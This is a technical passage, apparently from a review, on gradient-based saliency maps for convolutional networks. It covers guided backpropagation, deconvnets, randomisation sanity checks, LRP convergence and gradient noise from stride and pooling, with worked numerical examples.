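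"Striving for Simplicity: The All Convolutional Net" compared the methods with and without switches. To obtain switches, it replaced the strides in the trained ImageNet network with 2 by 2 max-pooling, although the network had never trained with pooling. It then visualised the strongest activations in the highest layers using the gradient, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation. The deconvnet failed completely without switches, while guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without them, an early sign that switches matter less than the ReLU masks.

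Adding pooling after training could have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage even when it had switches. Springenberg and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on CaffeNet, which was trained with max-pooling, and guided backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures. They judged all the results by eye and show four photographs for CaffeNet. The complete failure without switches is convincing even when judged by eye, particularly as it is expected from the deconvnet's rules. The CaffeNet comparison is weaker evidence because it shows only that the pictures were cleaner, and *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) later questioned whether such pictures depend on the chosen class and the learned weights.

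*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) notes that other researchers arrived at the guided backpropagation rule independently and called it DeSaliNet. It also tests two versions of guided backpropagation, one that changes every ReLU and one that changes only those in convolutional layers, so the name alone does not fully specify the calculation. In *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021) used a ResNet-34 on images of architectural styles and found a smaller benefit than the Freiburg pictures suggest. Guided backpropagation marked fewer pixels as important than the gradient did, and its map was only slightly sharper.

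### The three rules on one example

Take an input with two pixels, $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, and three hidden units:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$$

The output is $f = h_1 + 2h_2 - h_3$. In the forward pass the ReLUs receive 1, −1 and 3 and output 1, 0 and 3, so $f = 1 + 0 - 3 = -2$.

For the backward pass, each method starts with a signal of 1 at $f$. Multiplying by the output weights gives signals of 1, 2 and −1 at the three hidden units. The methods then apply their different rules at the ReLUs:

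| Hidden unit | Input to its ReLU | Signal from above | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $h_2$ | −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| $h_3$ | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient removes the signal at $h_2$ because that unit was inactive. The deconvnet removes the signal at $h_3$ because the signal is negative. Guided backpropagation removes both and leaves only the signal at $h_1$.

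The last step is the same for all three methods. Pixel $x_1$ enters $h_1$ and $h_3$ with a plus sign and $h_2$ with a minus sign, while $x_2$ enters $h_2$ and $h_3$ with a plus sign and $h_1$ with a minus sign:

| Method | Value for $x_1$ | Value for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 − 0 − 1 = 0 | −1 + 0 − 1 = −2 |
| Deconvnet | 1 − 2 + 0 = −1 | −1 + 2 + 0 = 1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 − 0 + 0 = 1 | −1 + 0 + 0 = −1 |

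Only the gradient, (0, −2), gives the rate at which $f$ changes with each pixel. Raising $x_1$ from 2 to 2.1 adds 0.1 to both $h_1$ and $h_3$, so $f$ stays at −2. Raising $x_2$ from 1 to 1.1 lowers $h_1$ by 0.1 and raises $h_3$ by 0.1, so $f$ falls to −2.2. Guided backpropagation gives the two pixels equal and opposite values, which is the pattern that excites $h_1$, the only active unit that raises $f$. But the positive value for $x_1$ wrongly suggests that brightening that pixel would increase $f$. Springenberg and colleagues say that their method computes an "imputed" version of the gradient, not the true gradient.

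The method gives $x_2$ a value of −1 even though it drops negative signals, because it drops them only at ReLUs. The first layer's filters lie below the lowest ReLU, so their negative weights can still produce negative values at the pixels.

According to the 2024 review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, a clear drawback of both the deconvnet and guided backpropagation is that they cannot identify negative influences on the output. They can also miss positive ones. In the example of the dog's two eyes, from Shrikumar and colleagues, the output is $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - i_1 - i_2)$. If both inputs are 0.3, the output is 0.6, which is below its maximum, and the gradient is 1 for each input. Guided backpropagation still gives zero for both because, like the deconvnet, it discards the negative signal at the hidden ReLU.

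### Units that pass negative values

ConvNeXt and ViT use GELU, and some other networks use a similar function called SiLU or Swish. *DAVE* (2026), a paper on explaining vision transformers, writes both as the input multiplied by a smooth gate:

$$\mathrm{GELU}(x) = x\,\Phi(x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(x) = x\,\sigma(x)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Both rise smoothly from 0 to 1. ReLU has the same form, with a gate that jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. For ReLU the gate is also the derivative (except at zero), so a single mask can serve as both. With a smooth gate the derivative has a second term. For example, the derivative of SiLU is $\sigma(x) + x\,\sigma(x)(1 - \sigma(x))$.

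GELU has a minimum of about −0.170 at $x = -0.752$, and SiLU has one of about −0.278 at $x = -1.278$, according to *Hierarchical Feature-level Reverse Propagation for Post-Training Neural Networks* (2025). To the left of each minimum the slope is negative, so raising the input lowers the output.

The two conditions in guided backpropagation lose their original meaning with activations such as GELU. The forward condition treats a unit with a negative input as switched off, but the unit still passes a small negative value to the next layer. The backward condition discards negative signals on the grounds that they come from units that lower the target, which is true only if the unit's output is positive. A GELU unit with an output of −0.15 and a weight of −1 adds 0.15 to the target, but the rule would discard its signal.

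For ReLU networks, guided backpropagation is the same as keeping a signal wherever the activation multiplied by the signal is positive. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) proves this using the fact that a ReLU's output is never negative. The two rules differ with GELU, because the product rule would keep the unit in the example above, where −0.15 × −1 is positive. Anyone extending guided backpropagation to GELU therefore has to choose between them.

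Springenberg and colleagues' largest CIFAR-10 network used leaky ReLUs, which let a small fraction of each negative input through, but the pictures in their paper come from networks with ordinary ReLUs.

### How software handles other activations

Most current libraries apply the rule to ReLUs and leave other activations alone. Captum, a library for PyTorch, changes the backward pass only at layers of PyTorch's ReLU class. If every activation in a network is a GELU, Captum's guided backpropagation and deconvnet functions both return the ordinary gradient. They raise no error, and they print a warning about setting hooks on ReLU activations whether or not the network has any. Someone who runs Captum's guided backpropagation on a ResNet and a ConvNeXt could therefore be comparing two different methods without knowing it.

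The same thing can happen in a ReLU network. According to Captum's documentation, the rule does not apply properly if the model calls ReLU as a function instead of including it as a layer. The medical imaging library MONAI searches for layers by the name "relu", so a ReLU stored under another name keeps its ordinary gradient.

Xplique's *Guided Backpropagation* page also defines the method only for ReLUs. Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* states that layers without a rule keep their ordinary gradient. This includes activations other than ReLUs, since the library's guided backpropagation setting has no rule for them.

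tf-keras-vis, a library for Keras models, also changes only ReLUs by default, but users can add other activations to the list. If they add GELU, the code ignores GELU's slope and applies the ReLU mask in its place. The library's documentation also warns of a debate over whether guided backpropagation explains models well at all.

A different approach is to soften the gate. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) multiplies the backward signal at a GELU by $\Phi(x/\tau)$, where the researcher chooses $\tau$ to set the gate's sharpness. Units with slightly negative inputs then contribute to the map, and negative backward signals also get through. This is a new method rather than a version of guided backpropagation, and the gate still isn't GELU's derivative.

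The choice can change the result considerably, as the worked example shows if GELUs replace its three ReLUs:

| Backward rule at each GELU | Value for $x_1$ | Value for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient, as in Captum | 0.24 | −2.26 |
| ReLU mask, as in tf-keras-vis with GELU added | 1 | −1 |
| Soft gate with $\tau = 1$ | −0.47 | −1.52 |

By the ordinary gradient, the output is more than nine times as sensitive to $x_2$ as to $x_1$. The ReLU mask gives the two pixels the same magnitude, as in the ReLU network, because it does not depend on the new activation function. The soft gate reverses the sign for $x_1$. At $h_2$, whose input is −1, GELU's true slope is about −0.08, but the soft gate passes on 0.16 of the signal.

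## Does the picture reflect the chosen unit and its weights, or the input image and the architecture?

The picture from a backward pass depends on the chosen unit, the network's weights, and the information about the photograph that the forward pass stored in the ReLU masks and pooling switches. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation give clearer pictures than the gradient, but a clear outline of a dog could come from the photograph alone. Four studies from 2016 to 2019 tried to separate these influences, mostly by changing one at a time.

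### Changing the unit but keeping the photograph

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient Deconvolutional Networks*, treated the early backward methods as members of one family. At a max-pooling layer, the signal can return to the position stored in the switch or simply to the centre of the pooling region. At a ReLU, a method can apply the forward mask, the backward ReLU, both or neither. These choices give eight reversed networks, which take different information from the forward pass:

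| Rule at each ReLU | Unpooling with switches | Unpooling to the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Forward mask and backward ReLU | Masks and switches (guided backpropagation) | Masks |
| Backward ReLU only | Switches (deconvnet) | Nothing |
| Forward mask only | Masks and switches (gradient) | Masks |
| Neither | Switches | Nothing |

They ran all eight on a photograph of a trilobite and visualised the most active unit in the last pooling layer. (They call the network AlexNet in the text but VGG-16 in the caption under the pictures.) They concluded that a method needs the backward ReLU to recover the edges in the photograph. The forward masks made the pictures much sharper, and the switches made them slightly clearer.

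They then tested whether the picture depends on the unit. They ran AlexNet on a photograph of a house, kept the masks and switches fixed, and started the backward pass in turn from the most active unit in a layer, another unit chosen at random, and a random positive mixture of all the units. For each of the three named methods, the pictures from these starting points barely differed, particularly when the pass started from the class scores.

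This weakens the usual reading of a deconvnet projection. Zeiler and Fergus picked photographs that excited a unit strongly, so the photographs are already evidence about the unit. The projection is meant to show which part of each photograph mattered, but in a deep layer another unit's projection would look much the same. Their grey-square checks are better evidence because those checks measured the unit's own response.

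Pictures from different layers differed in how much of the photograph they covered. Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute this to the receptive field, which depends on filter sizes, strides and pooling. In VGG-16, the picture of a unit in the last pooling layer seemed to cover only part of the unit's receptive field until they brightened the faint values. The picture also faded towards the sides when the filter weights were random and no masks or switches were used. This fading comes from the architecture, though a reader could easily take it as a sign that the unit ignores the surroundings.

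The maps can still locate objects. Mahendran and Vedaldi used them to separate object from background in 4276 ImageNet photographs, with a colour-based segmentation step like the one Simonyan and colleagues had used. They scored each result with the overlap measure that the ImageNet contest used for boxes. With AlexNet, the gradient scored 57.1%, guided backpropagation 55.6% and the deconvnet 48.3%. A fixed blob in the middle of every photograph scored 46.3%, which suggests that the gradient adds information about location while the deconvnet adds very little. More than half of the object categories were absent from the network's training data, which fits the view that these maps find whatever object is in the foreground rather than the chosen class.

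For the gradient, later measurements seem to contradict the house experiment. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) picked two class scores at random for each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs and measured the distance between the maps for those scores. In VGG-16, the distance was much larger for the gradient than for the deconvnet or guided backpropagation. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the deconvnet and guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same.

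Both results could be right. Mahendran and Vedaldi compared pictures by eye, and gradient maps for different classes may all be strongest on the house. A distance measure compares maps pixel by pixel, and two noisy maps can cover the same house but differ at almost every pixel in it. For guided backpropagation and the deconvnet, both studies found that the choice of class hardly matters.

### How much do the switches matter?

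Springenberg and colleagues reported that the deconvnet fails completely in high layers without switches, whereas Mahendran and Vedaldi found that switches improve clarity only slightly. Much of this conflict disappears once we separate the deconvnet from guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation still uses the forward masks when it has no switches, and both groups got clear pictures from it that way. Mahendran and Vedaldi thought these pictures were crisper than the deconvnet's pictures with switches.

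Without switches, however, the deconvnet gives the same pattern for every photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi's general remark about switches therefore holds for the versions with forward masks, but it can't hold for the deconvnet if the purpose is to show what a unit responded to in a particular photograph, a point on which Springenberg and colleagues were right.

Mahendran and Vedaldi also measured how much information about the photograph the masks and switches contain. They trained a second network to reconstruct the photograph from the first network's output, with the masks, the switches or both as extra input. The error with switches alone was 36% lower than with masks alone, and adding the masks to the switches lowered it by only another 15%. So the switches hold more information about the photograph than the masks do, even though guided backpropagation hardly needs them. A trained network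 can learn to use all the information in the masks and switches, while a backward pass only applies fixed rules to them.

They compare this record to the phase of a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. The phase is the position of each wave's peaks, and the amplitude is the wave's strength. If we keep the phases and replace the amplitudes with random numbers, the edges of the original image remain visible. Masks and switches similarly record where features are but not how strong they are, and sending a random positive signal back through them also produces a picture with recognisable edges.

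### How a backward pass can redraw the photograph

Nie and colleagues explain mathematically why the photograph reappears. They start with a network that has learned nothing. It has one convolutional layer with $N$ filters $w_i$, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer with weights $V_{ij,k}$ that gives the class scores. All the weights are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$. If $y_j$ is the patch of the image under the filter at position $j$, the score for class $k$ is

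$$f_k(x) = \sum_i \sum_j V_{ij,k}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot y_j)$$

Guided backpropagation changes the signals in two ways. The backward ReLU removes the negative weights $V_{ij,k}$, so the remaining signals have a positive average. The forward mask removes every filter that did not respond to the patch. The filters that remain all point roughly in the direction of the patch, because a filter responds only if its product with the patch is positive. Their average is

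$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}(w\cdot y>0)\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

which is the patch itself, rescaled. The backward pass then puts each rescaled patch back in its place and adds up the overlaps, which gives approximately the original image. The class $k$ has dropped out, since the positive signals have the same average for every class.

Eight filters are enough to show the averaging step. Let the patch have two pixels, $(2, 1)$, and let the filters be $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$ and the negatives of these four. Only the four filters listed respond to the patch, since their negatives give negative products:

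| Method | Signals from above | Filters that contribute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | All 1 | The four that respond | (3, 1) |
| Deconvnet without pooling | All 1 | All eight | (0, 0) |
| Gradient | 1, −1, −1, 1 | The four that respond | (1, −3) |

The guided result, $(3, 1)$, points in nearly the same direction as the patch. For the patch $(1, 2)$, it would be $(1, 3)$. The deconvnet includes the filters that did not respond, so the contributions cancel. The gradient keeps the signs of the signals from above, so when those signs are random, the result is unrelated to the patch. Nie and colleagues prove that with many filters, the gradient and the deconvnet without pooling both give approximately random noise.

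Max-pooling brings the deconvnet closer to guided backpropagation. The largest value in a pooling region is usually positive, so the switches usually record positions where the filter responded and act as an approximate forward mask. The mask is only approximate because a filter may respond nowhere in a region, or at several positions when the switch records only one. Nie and colleagues suggest that this mismatch causes the texture-like patterns in deconvnet pictures. When they added max-pooling to a random three-layer network, the deconvnet's picture of a tabby cat changed from noise to something recognisable. Springenberg and colleagues' all-convolutional network was a hard case for the deconvnet because it has no max-pooling, and so no switches.

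Local connections matter because larger patches need more filters for a good average. For patches of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, about a thousand filters suffice for an error below 0.1. In a fully connected layer, the patch is the whole image. Nie and colleagues tried such a layer with 70,000 hidden units on an image of only 64 by 64 pixels, and guided backpropagation still gave a worse picture than it did with a convolutional layer of 64 filters.

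The proof relies on strong assumptions. It treats all patches as vectors of equal length, but a bright patch has a longer vector than a dark one, so the formula would recover an image with the brightness evened out. It also ignores the image borders. The extension to deep networks treats the signals that reach the first layer as independent random numbers, which is only approximately true even before training.

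The central assumption fails after training, because learned filters no longer point in all directions equally. Patches that excite few filters, such as plain sky, then fade from the picture, which Nie and colleagues call partial recovery. To explain why the class still doesn't matter, they compare histograms of the weights into two units of VGG-16's first fully connected layer and find them very similar. This is weak evidence that all such units have nearly the same guided picture, since two units can have the same histogram with the weights in a different order. The distances over 10,000 photographs are much better evidence.

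They also loaded VGG-16's trained weights only up to a certain layer and left the later layers random. As they loaded more trained convolutional layers, more of the background disappeared from the guided backpropagation picture. Loading the trained fully connected layers as well made almost no difference. Guided backpropagation therefore depends on the learned weights of the convolutional layers, but hardly on those of the fully connected layers, which turn features into class scores.

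### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this kind of check into a general test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when random weights replace the learned ones. In the "cascading" version, they randomised the network from the class scores downwards, one block at a time, and compared each new map with the original. In another version, they randomised a single layer and left the others alone.

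The largest network was Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet and randomised in 17 steps. They also used a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, both trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. To compare maps, they used:

- the rank correlation between pixel values, both with their signs and with absolute values
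- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows and equals 1 for identical images
- the correlation between histograms of edge directions.

A separate test trained a new network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should not mark the features that identify a digit.

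| Method | After randomising the weights | After randomising the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Changes |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Outline stays visible, signs change | Outline stays visible, signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Changes, but still marks most of the digit |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass their tests, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. Grad-CAM makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that map by the one from guided backpropagation. In one example, they applied guided backpropagation to an X-ray of a child's hand, using a network trained to estimate age from bones. The resulting map was practically indistinguishable from the map of a network with random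 weights.

Whether a method passes the randomisation test depends partly on the similarity measure. For integrated gradients on Inception v3, the rank correlation with signs fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, while the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. Multiplying the gradient by the input explains much of this. The black background of an MNIST digit has the value zero, so the product is zero there whatever the gradient is, and the digit's shape always shows. For Grad-CAM, SSIM stayed about as high as for guided backpropagation, so the conclusion that Grad-CAM passes depends on other evidence.

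Guided backpropagation's maps do change when a network's early layers are randomised, so the claim that they never change was too strong. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the maps identical in this case. Nie and colleagues had already seen the picture blur when only VGG-16's first layer was random. Sixt and colleagues' corrected maps still stayed the same when they randomised the last layer, which is more damaging because the method is supposed to explain a classification.

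Architecture can produce an outline even with the plain gradient. Adebayo and colleagues consider a network with a single 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU, and a sum over all positions. The derivative at a pixel depends on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are active. In a flat area all nine are in the same state, so the derivative is constant, but at an edge the pattern changes. The map therefore resembles the output of an edge detector, which needs no training. This is consistent with Nie and colleagues' result that an untrained network's gradient looks like noise, because their network mixes hundreds of filters with random signs.

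### Why later layers can stop mattering

Like guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can ignore the last layers. LRP starts from a class score and shares it out among the units below, layer by layer, instead of computing a derivative. Its $z^+$ rule counts only positive contributions. If three inputs contribute 3, 1 and −2 to a unit, the first gets three-quarters of the unit's share, the second gets one-quarter and the third gets nothing.

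Crossing a layer with this rule means multiplying by a matrix that has no negative entries. Take a toy network with two units in each layer, and suppose every layer uses the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

We can start with the whole share on the "dog" unit or the whole share on the "cat" unit:

| Layers crossed | Starting from "dog" | Starting from "cat" |
|---|---|---|
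| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.700, 0.300 | 0.400, 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.610, 0.390 | 0.520, 0.480 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 |
| 5 | 0.572, 0.428 | 0.570, 0.430 |

After five layers, the explanation for "dog" is practically the explanation for "cat". Each result is a weighted average of the columns of the matrices below, so it lies between them, and the space between the columns shrinks with every multiplication. Sixt and colleagues prove that a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which has the form $c\gamma^T$. Multiplying it by any starting vector $v$ gives

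$$c\gamma^T v = (\gamma \cdot v)\,c$$

The starting vector $v$ changes only the factor in front of the fixed direction $c$. Researchers usually rescale a map before displaying it, so $v$ can visibly change only the map's sign.

The theorem assumes that the matrices converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. It also applies to infinitely many layers, so its relevance to a real network depends on how fast the product converges. In simulations with random non-negative matrices of VGG-16's sizes, the columns became identical to within rounding error after seven multiplications.

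Architecture affects how fast the explanations converge. Fully connected layers mix all positions and meet the theorem's conditions. A 1 by 1 convolution never mixes positions, so the explanations converge separately at each location and the differences between locations remain. A 3 by 3 convolution mixes neighbouring positions slowly in a large map, but ResNet-50's last maps are only 7 by 7, so a few such layers in sequence cover the whole map.

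Sixt and colleagues measured convergence in trained networks by sending pairs of random vectors back from a late layer and calculating the cosine of the angle between the results at each layer below. A cosine of 1 means the two directions are identical. They used 200 images and tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. The cosine reached at least 0.99 for almost all the methods with modified backward rules, but not for DeepLIFT or the basic LRP rule, which in a plain ReLU network equals the gradient times the input. With the $z^+$ rule, it exceeded 0.999999 even in the six-layer network.

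Negative entries help prevent convergence but aren't always enough. An LRP rule that gives positive contributions twice the weight of negative ones still converged. DeepLIFT avoids convergence by letting positive and negative contributions affect each other, and it converged when Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction.

The theorem does not apply to guided backpropagation and the deconvnet, because their backward ReLU acts on the signal itself and the backward pass is therefore not a multiplication by fixed matrices. For these methods, Sixt and colleagues refer to Nie and colleagues' image-recovery argument, but their own measurements show the same symptom. When Sixt and colleagues compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, SSIM was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest.

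A common remedy is to use the basic LRP rule in the fully connected layers and a rule that favours positive contributions in the convolutional ones. In VGG-16, changing the weights then makes some regions of the map stronger and others weaker, but the details within each region stay the same. The remedy fails in ResNet-50, where global average pooling sends the same signal to every position of the last feature maps and the convolutions below mix the remaining signal.

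Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed the problem because most photographs in the standard datasets contain one main object. A map that marks the only object looks right for whichever class we ask about. They add that the problem may do little harm in some applications, such as finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local features are enough and there is no competing evidence.

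### Objections to the randomisation test

Several researchers accept that explanations should depend on the weights but dispute what the weight randomisation test measures. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task can confound it. If an image contains only one object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both respond to that object, and similar maps would then be correct. On tasks designed to remove this confounding, guided backpropagation did as well as the gradient. This weakens the evidence from weight randomisation but does not affect the comparisons between class scores, because those use the same trained network throughout.

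In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) show that two tests rank methods differently. They blurred the 30 regions that each map marked as most important and measured how far the network's output fell, using 1000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, including ResNet-50. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did clearly better on this test than the gradient and integrated gradients, although they do worse under randomisation. Several members of the group had helped to introduce LRP, so they had a stake in the question, but their objections to the randomisation test can be checked independently.

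One objection to the test is that a method that returned random dots would get an excellent score, because SSIM is close to zero for two unrelated noisy maps. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this in their calibration, where the SSIM between gradient maps and random ones averaged 0.00027. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are themselves noisy, so part of their good score may be unrelated to the learned weights.

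Another objection is that randomising the top of a network leaves much of it intact. The lower layers still respond strongly to the same parts of the photograph, and these strong activations tend to dominate the output of the random layers above. Binder and colleagues calculate that if one of two equally large groups of units has activations at least five times those of the other, there is about a 6% chance that the weaker group contributes more to a positive output. The map should therefore keep some of its structure.

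Skip connections strengthen this effect. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolution near the top of ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, because the skip connection carried the old signal past the random weights. The LRP map also hardly changed. A completely different map would have misrepresented the network, so the same score on the randomisation test means something different in a ResNet than in VGG.

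Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether a map responds to the weights at all, but can't rank methods that do respond. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the test similarly, as a necessary condition for any explanation. Binder and colleagues concede that their own blurring test feeds the network unnatural images. A map can also do well on it by marking the main object, even without distinguishing between classes, because blurring that object usually lowers the score. Guided backpropagation can therefore do well on the blurring test and still fail to explain why the network chose "dog" over "cat".

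The same objections don't apply to the evidence against LRP's $z^+$ rule. Sixt and colleagues compared random backward vectors without changing the network's weights, and on one photograph the rule gave almost identical maps for the classes Persian cat and King Charles spaniel.

More recent papers mostly accept these failures and try to explain what the pictures do show. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, traces guided backpropagation's failure to its modified backward rule and recommends that researchers report such choices. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that these maps represent the input information used in a decision rather than how much each pixel mattered. This proposal fits the way trained convolutional layers remove background from a guided backpropagation picture.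 It is harder to reconcile with the results for VGG-16, where giving the fully connected layers random weights changes the decision completely but leaves the picture almost unchanged.

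## Why are gradients noisy, and how much of the noise comes from stride, pooling and depth?

A gradient map often looks like scattered bright dots, with the object only faintly visible among them. Guided backpropagation removes the dots by changing how gradients pass back through ReLUs, but the resulting map hardly depends on the chosen class. To remove the dots and keep the map specific to the class, we first have to know what causes them.

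"Noise" in a gradient here means differences between neighbouring pixels that nothing in the photograph explains. Backpropagation gives the derivative exactly, so these differences are not calculation errors. Stride and max-pooling create them by treating neighbouring positions unequally. Depth also makes the gradient change abruptly from one image to the next.

### Stride

Take a row of pixels and a filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time. Its first output covers pixels 1 to 3, its second covers pixels 3 to 5, and so on. If every weight is 1 and the gradient arriving at every output is 1, a pixel's gradient is the number of outputs that cover it:

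| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by outputs | 1 | 1 | 1, 2 | 2 | 2, 3 | 3 | 3, 4 | 4 |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The pixel values play no part in this calculation, so the pattern is the same for a dog and for a blank wall.

*Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) first explained the pattern in networks that generate images. These networks often enlarge a small map with a transposed convolution, the same operation as the backward pass of a strided convolution. This operation covers pixels unevenly whenever the filter's width is not a multiple of the stride. The unevenness multiplies across two dimensions, so with this filter some pixels get four times the gradient of others nearby, in a checkerboard pattern.

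The same count, again with equal weights, gives different results for the first layers of well-known networks:

| First layer of | Filter width | Stride | Outputs covering a pixel, in one direction | Largest ratio in two dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 11 | 4 | 2 or 3 | 2.25 |
| Zeiler and Fergus's network, ResNet | 7 | 2 | 3 or 4 | 1.78 |
| ConvNeXt | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The gradient can be uneven even when a filter covers every pixel equally often, because the filter's weights differ. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 2 by 2 filter with three weights of 1 and one of −1, moved in steps of two. It covers every pixel once, but one pixel in four gets a gradient of −1 and the rest get 1. Odena and colleagues found that networks with even coverage often learn weights that cause similar but milder patterns.

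They also showed that the pattern can be strong enough to affect what another network learns. In a generative adversarial network, a generator learns to make images using gradients from a second network, the discriminator. The generated images had a strong pattern that repeated every two pixels when the discriminator's first layer had a stride of 2, and a very mild one when the stride was 1. They showed this with example images but did not measure it.

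Herdt and colleagues measured the effect of removing strides in five ResNet-based networks trained on ImageNet or on tissue scans. They replaced every strided convolution except the first with a stride-1 convolution, a step that shrinks the map by blending neighbouring values, and a second stride-1 convolution. They trained only these new parts, to reproduce the outputs of the original layers. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.15% to 76.05%.

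The gradient maps, computed at hidden layers rather than at the pixels, became much smoother. Their total variation, which is the sum of the differences between neighbouring values after the map is rescaled, fell by an average of 31.5% (range 18.2% to 58.0%). Two networks can therefore make almost the same predictions but have gradients of very different smoothness. The 31.5% isn't the stride's share of the noise, though, because a perfect map would also vary from place to place, and the new layers may also add some smoothing.

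An easier fix is to smooth the gradient at each strided convolution, without changing the network, by averaging it with three copies shifted by one position. Herdt and colleagues point out that the map may then no longer explain the original network. To test this, they built a forward pass that matches the smoothed backward rule by averaging the outputs for four shifted inputs. With this forward pass, ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 73.00%. ResNet-34's fell from 73.29% to 53.25%, so its smoothed gradient corresponds to a much less accurate classifier than the one it is supposed to explain.

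### Max-pooling

Max-pooling over 2 by 2 regions passes the gradient to only one of the four positions in each region, while average pooling gives each position a quarter of it. The position that max-pooling selects depends on the photograph, so the pattern is less regular than a checkerboard. Odena and colleagues suspected that max-pooling causes the irregular part of the noise.

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) tested this by splitting gradient maps into waves of different frequencies. A speckled map has strong high frequencies, meaning waves that rise and fall within a few pixels. VGG-16 shows the effect of pooling most clearly, because all its convolutions have a stride of 1. As the gradient passed back from the class score, its high-frequency content jumped at each max-pooling layer and fell across the convolutions in between. An untrained VGG-16 had a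 similar profile, so the jumps come from the architecture rather than learning. With average pooling, the gradient had less high-frequency content after a pooling layer than after a convolution.

ResNet-50 gave similar curves, but the version with average pooling also replaced the strided convolutions, so that comparison cannot separate the effect of max-pooling from that of strided convolutions. In VGG-16, Muzellec and colleagues also varied the stride of the max-pooling. A stride of 1 added less high-frequency content than a stride of 2, while a stride of 4 added about as much as a stride of 2. The noise therefore comes partly from shrinking the map, and not only from picking the largest value.

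If the high frequencies are noise, removing them should improve the maps. Muzellec and colleagues' method, FORGrad, filters them out of the gradient and chooses the cut-off separately for each network and saliency method. They scored the maps by "faithfulness", which combines two tests. Insertion adds pixels to an empty image, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records how quickly the class probability rises. Deletion removes pixels in the same order and records how quickly it falls. Here are the scores before and after filtering:

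| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.18 → 0.27 | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 → 0.34 | −0.02 → 0.06 | 0.05 → 0.10 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |

Filtering helped the plain gradient most in ResNet-50 and hardly at all in ViT, which Muzellec and colleagues attribute to ViT's lack of pooling and striding. ConvNeXt has no max-pooling either, so its improvement must have another cause, perhaps its strided convolutions. They also claim that filtering never lowers the score, but it did for integrated gradients on ConvNeXt.

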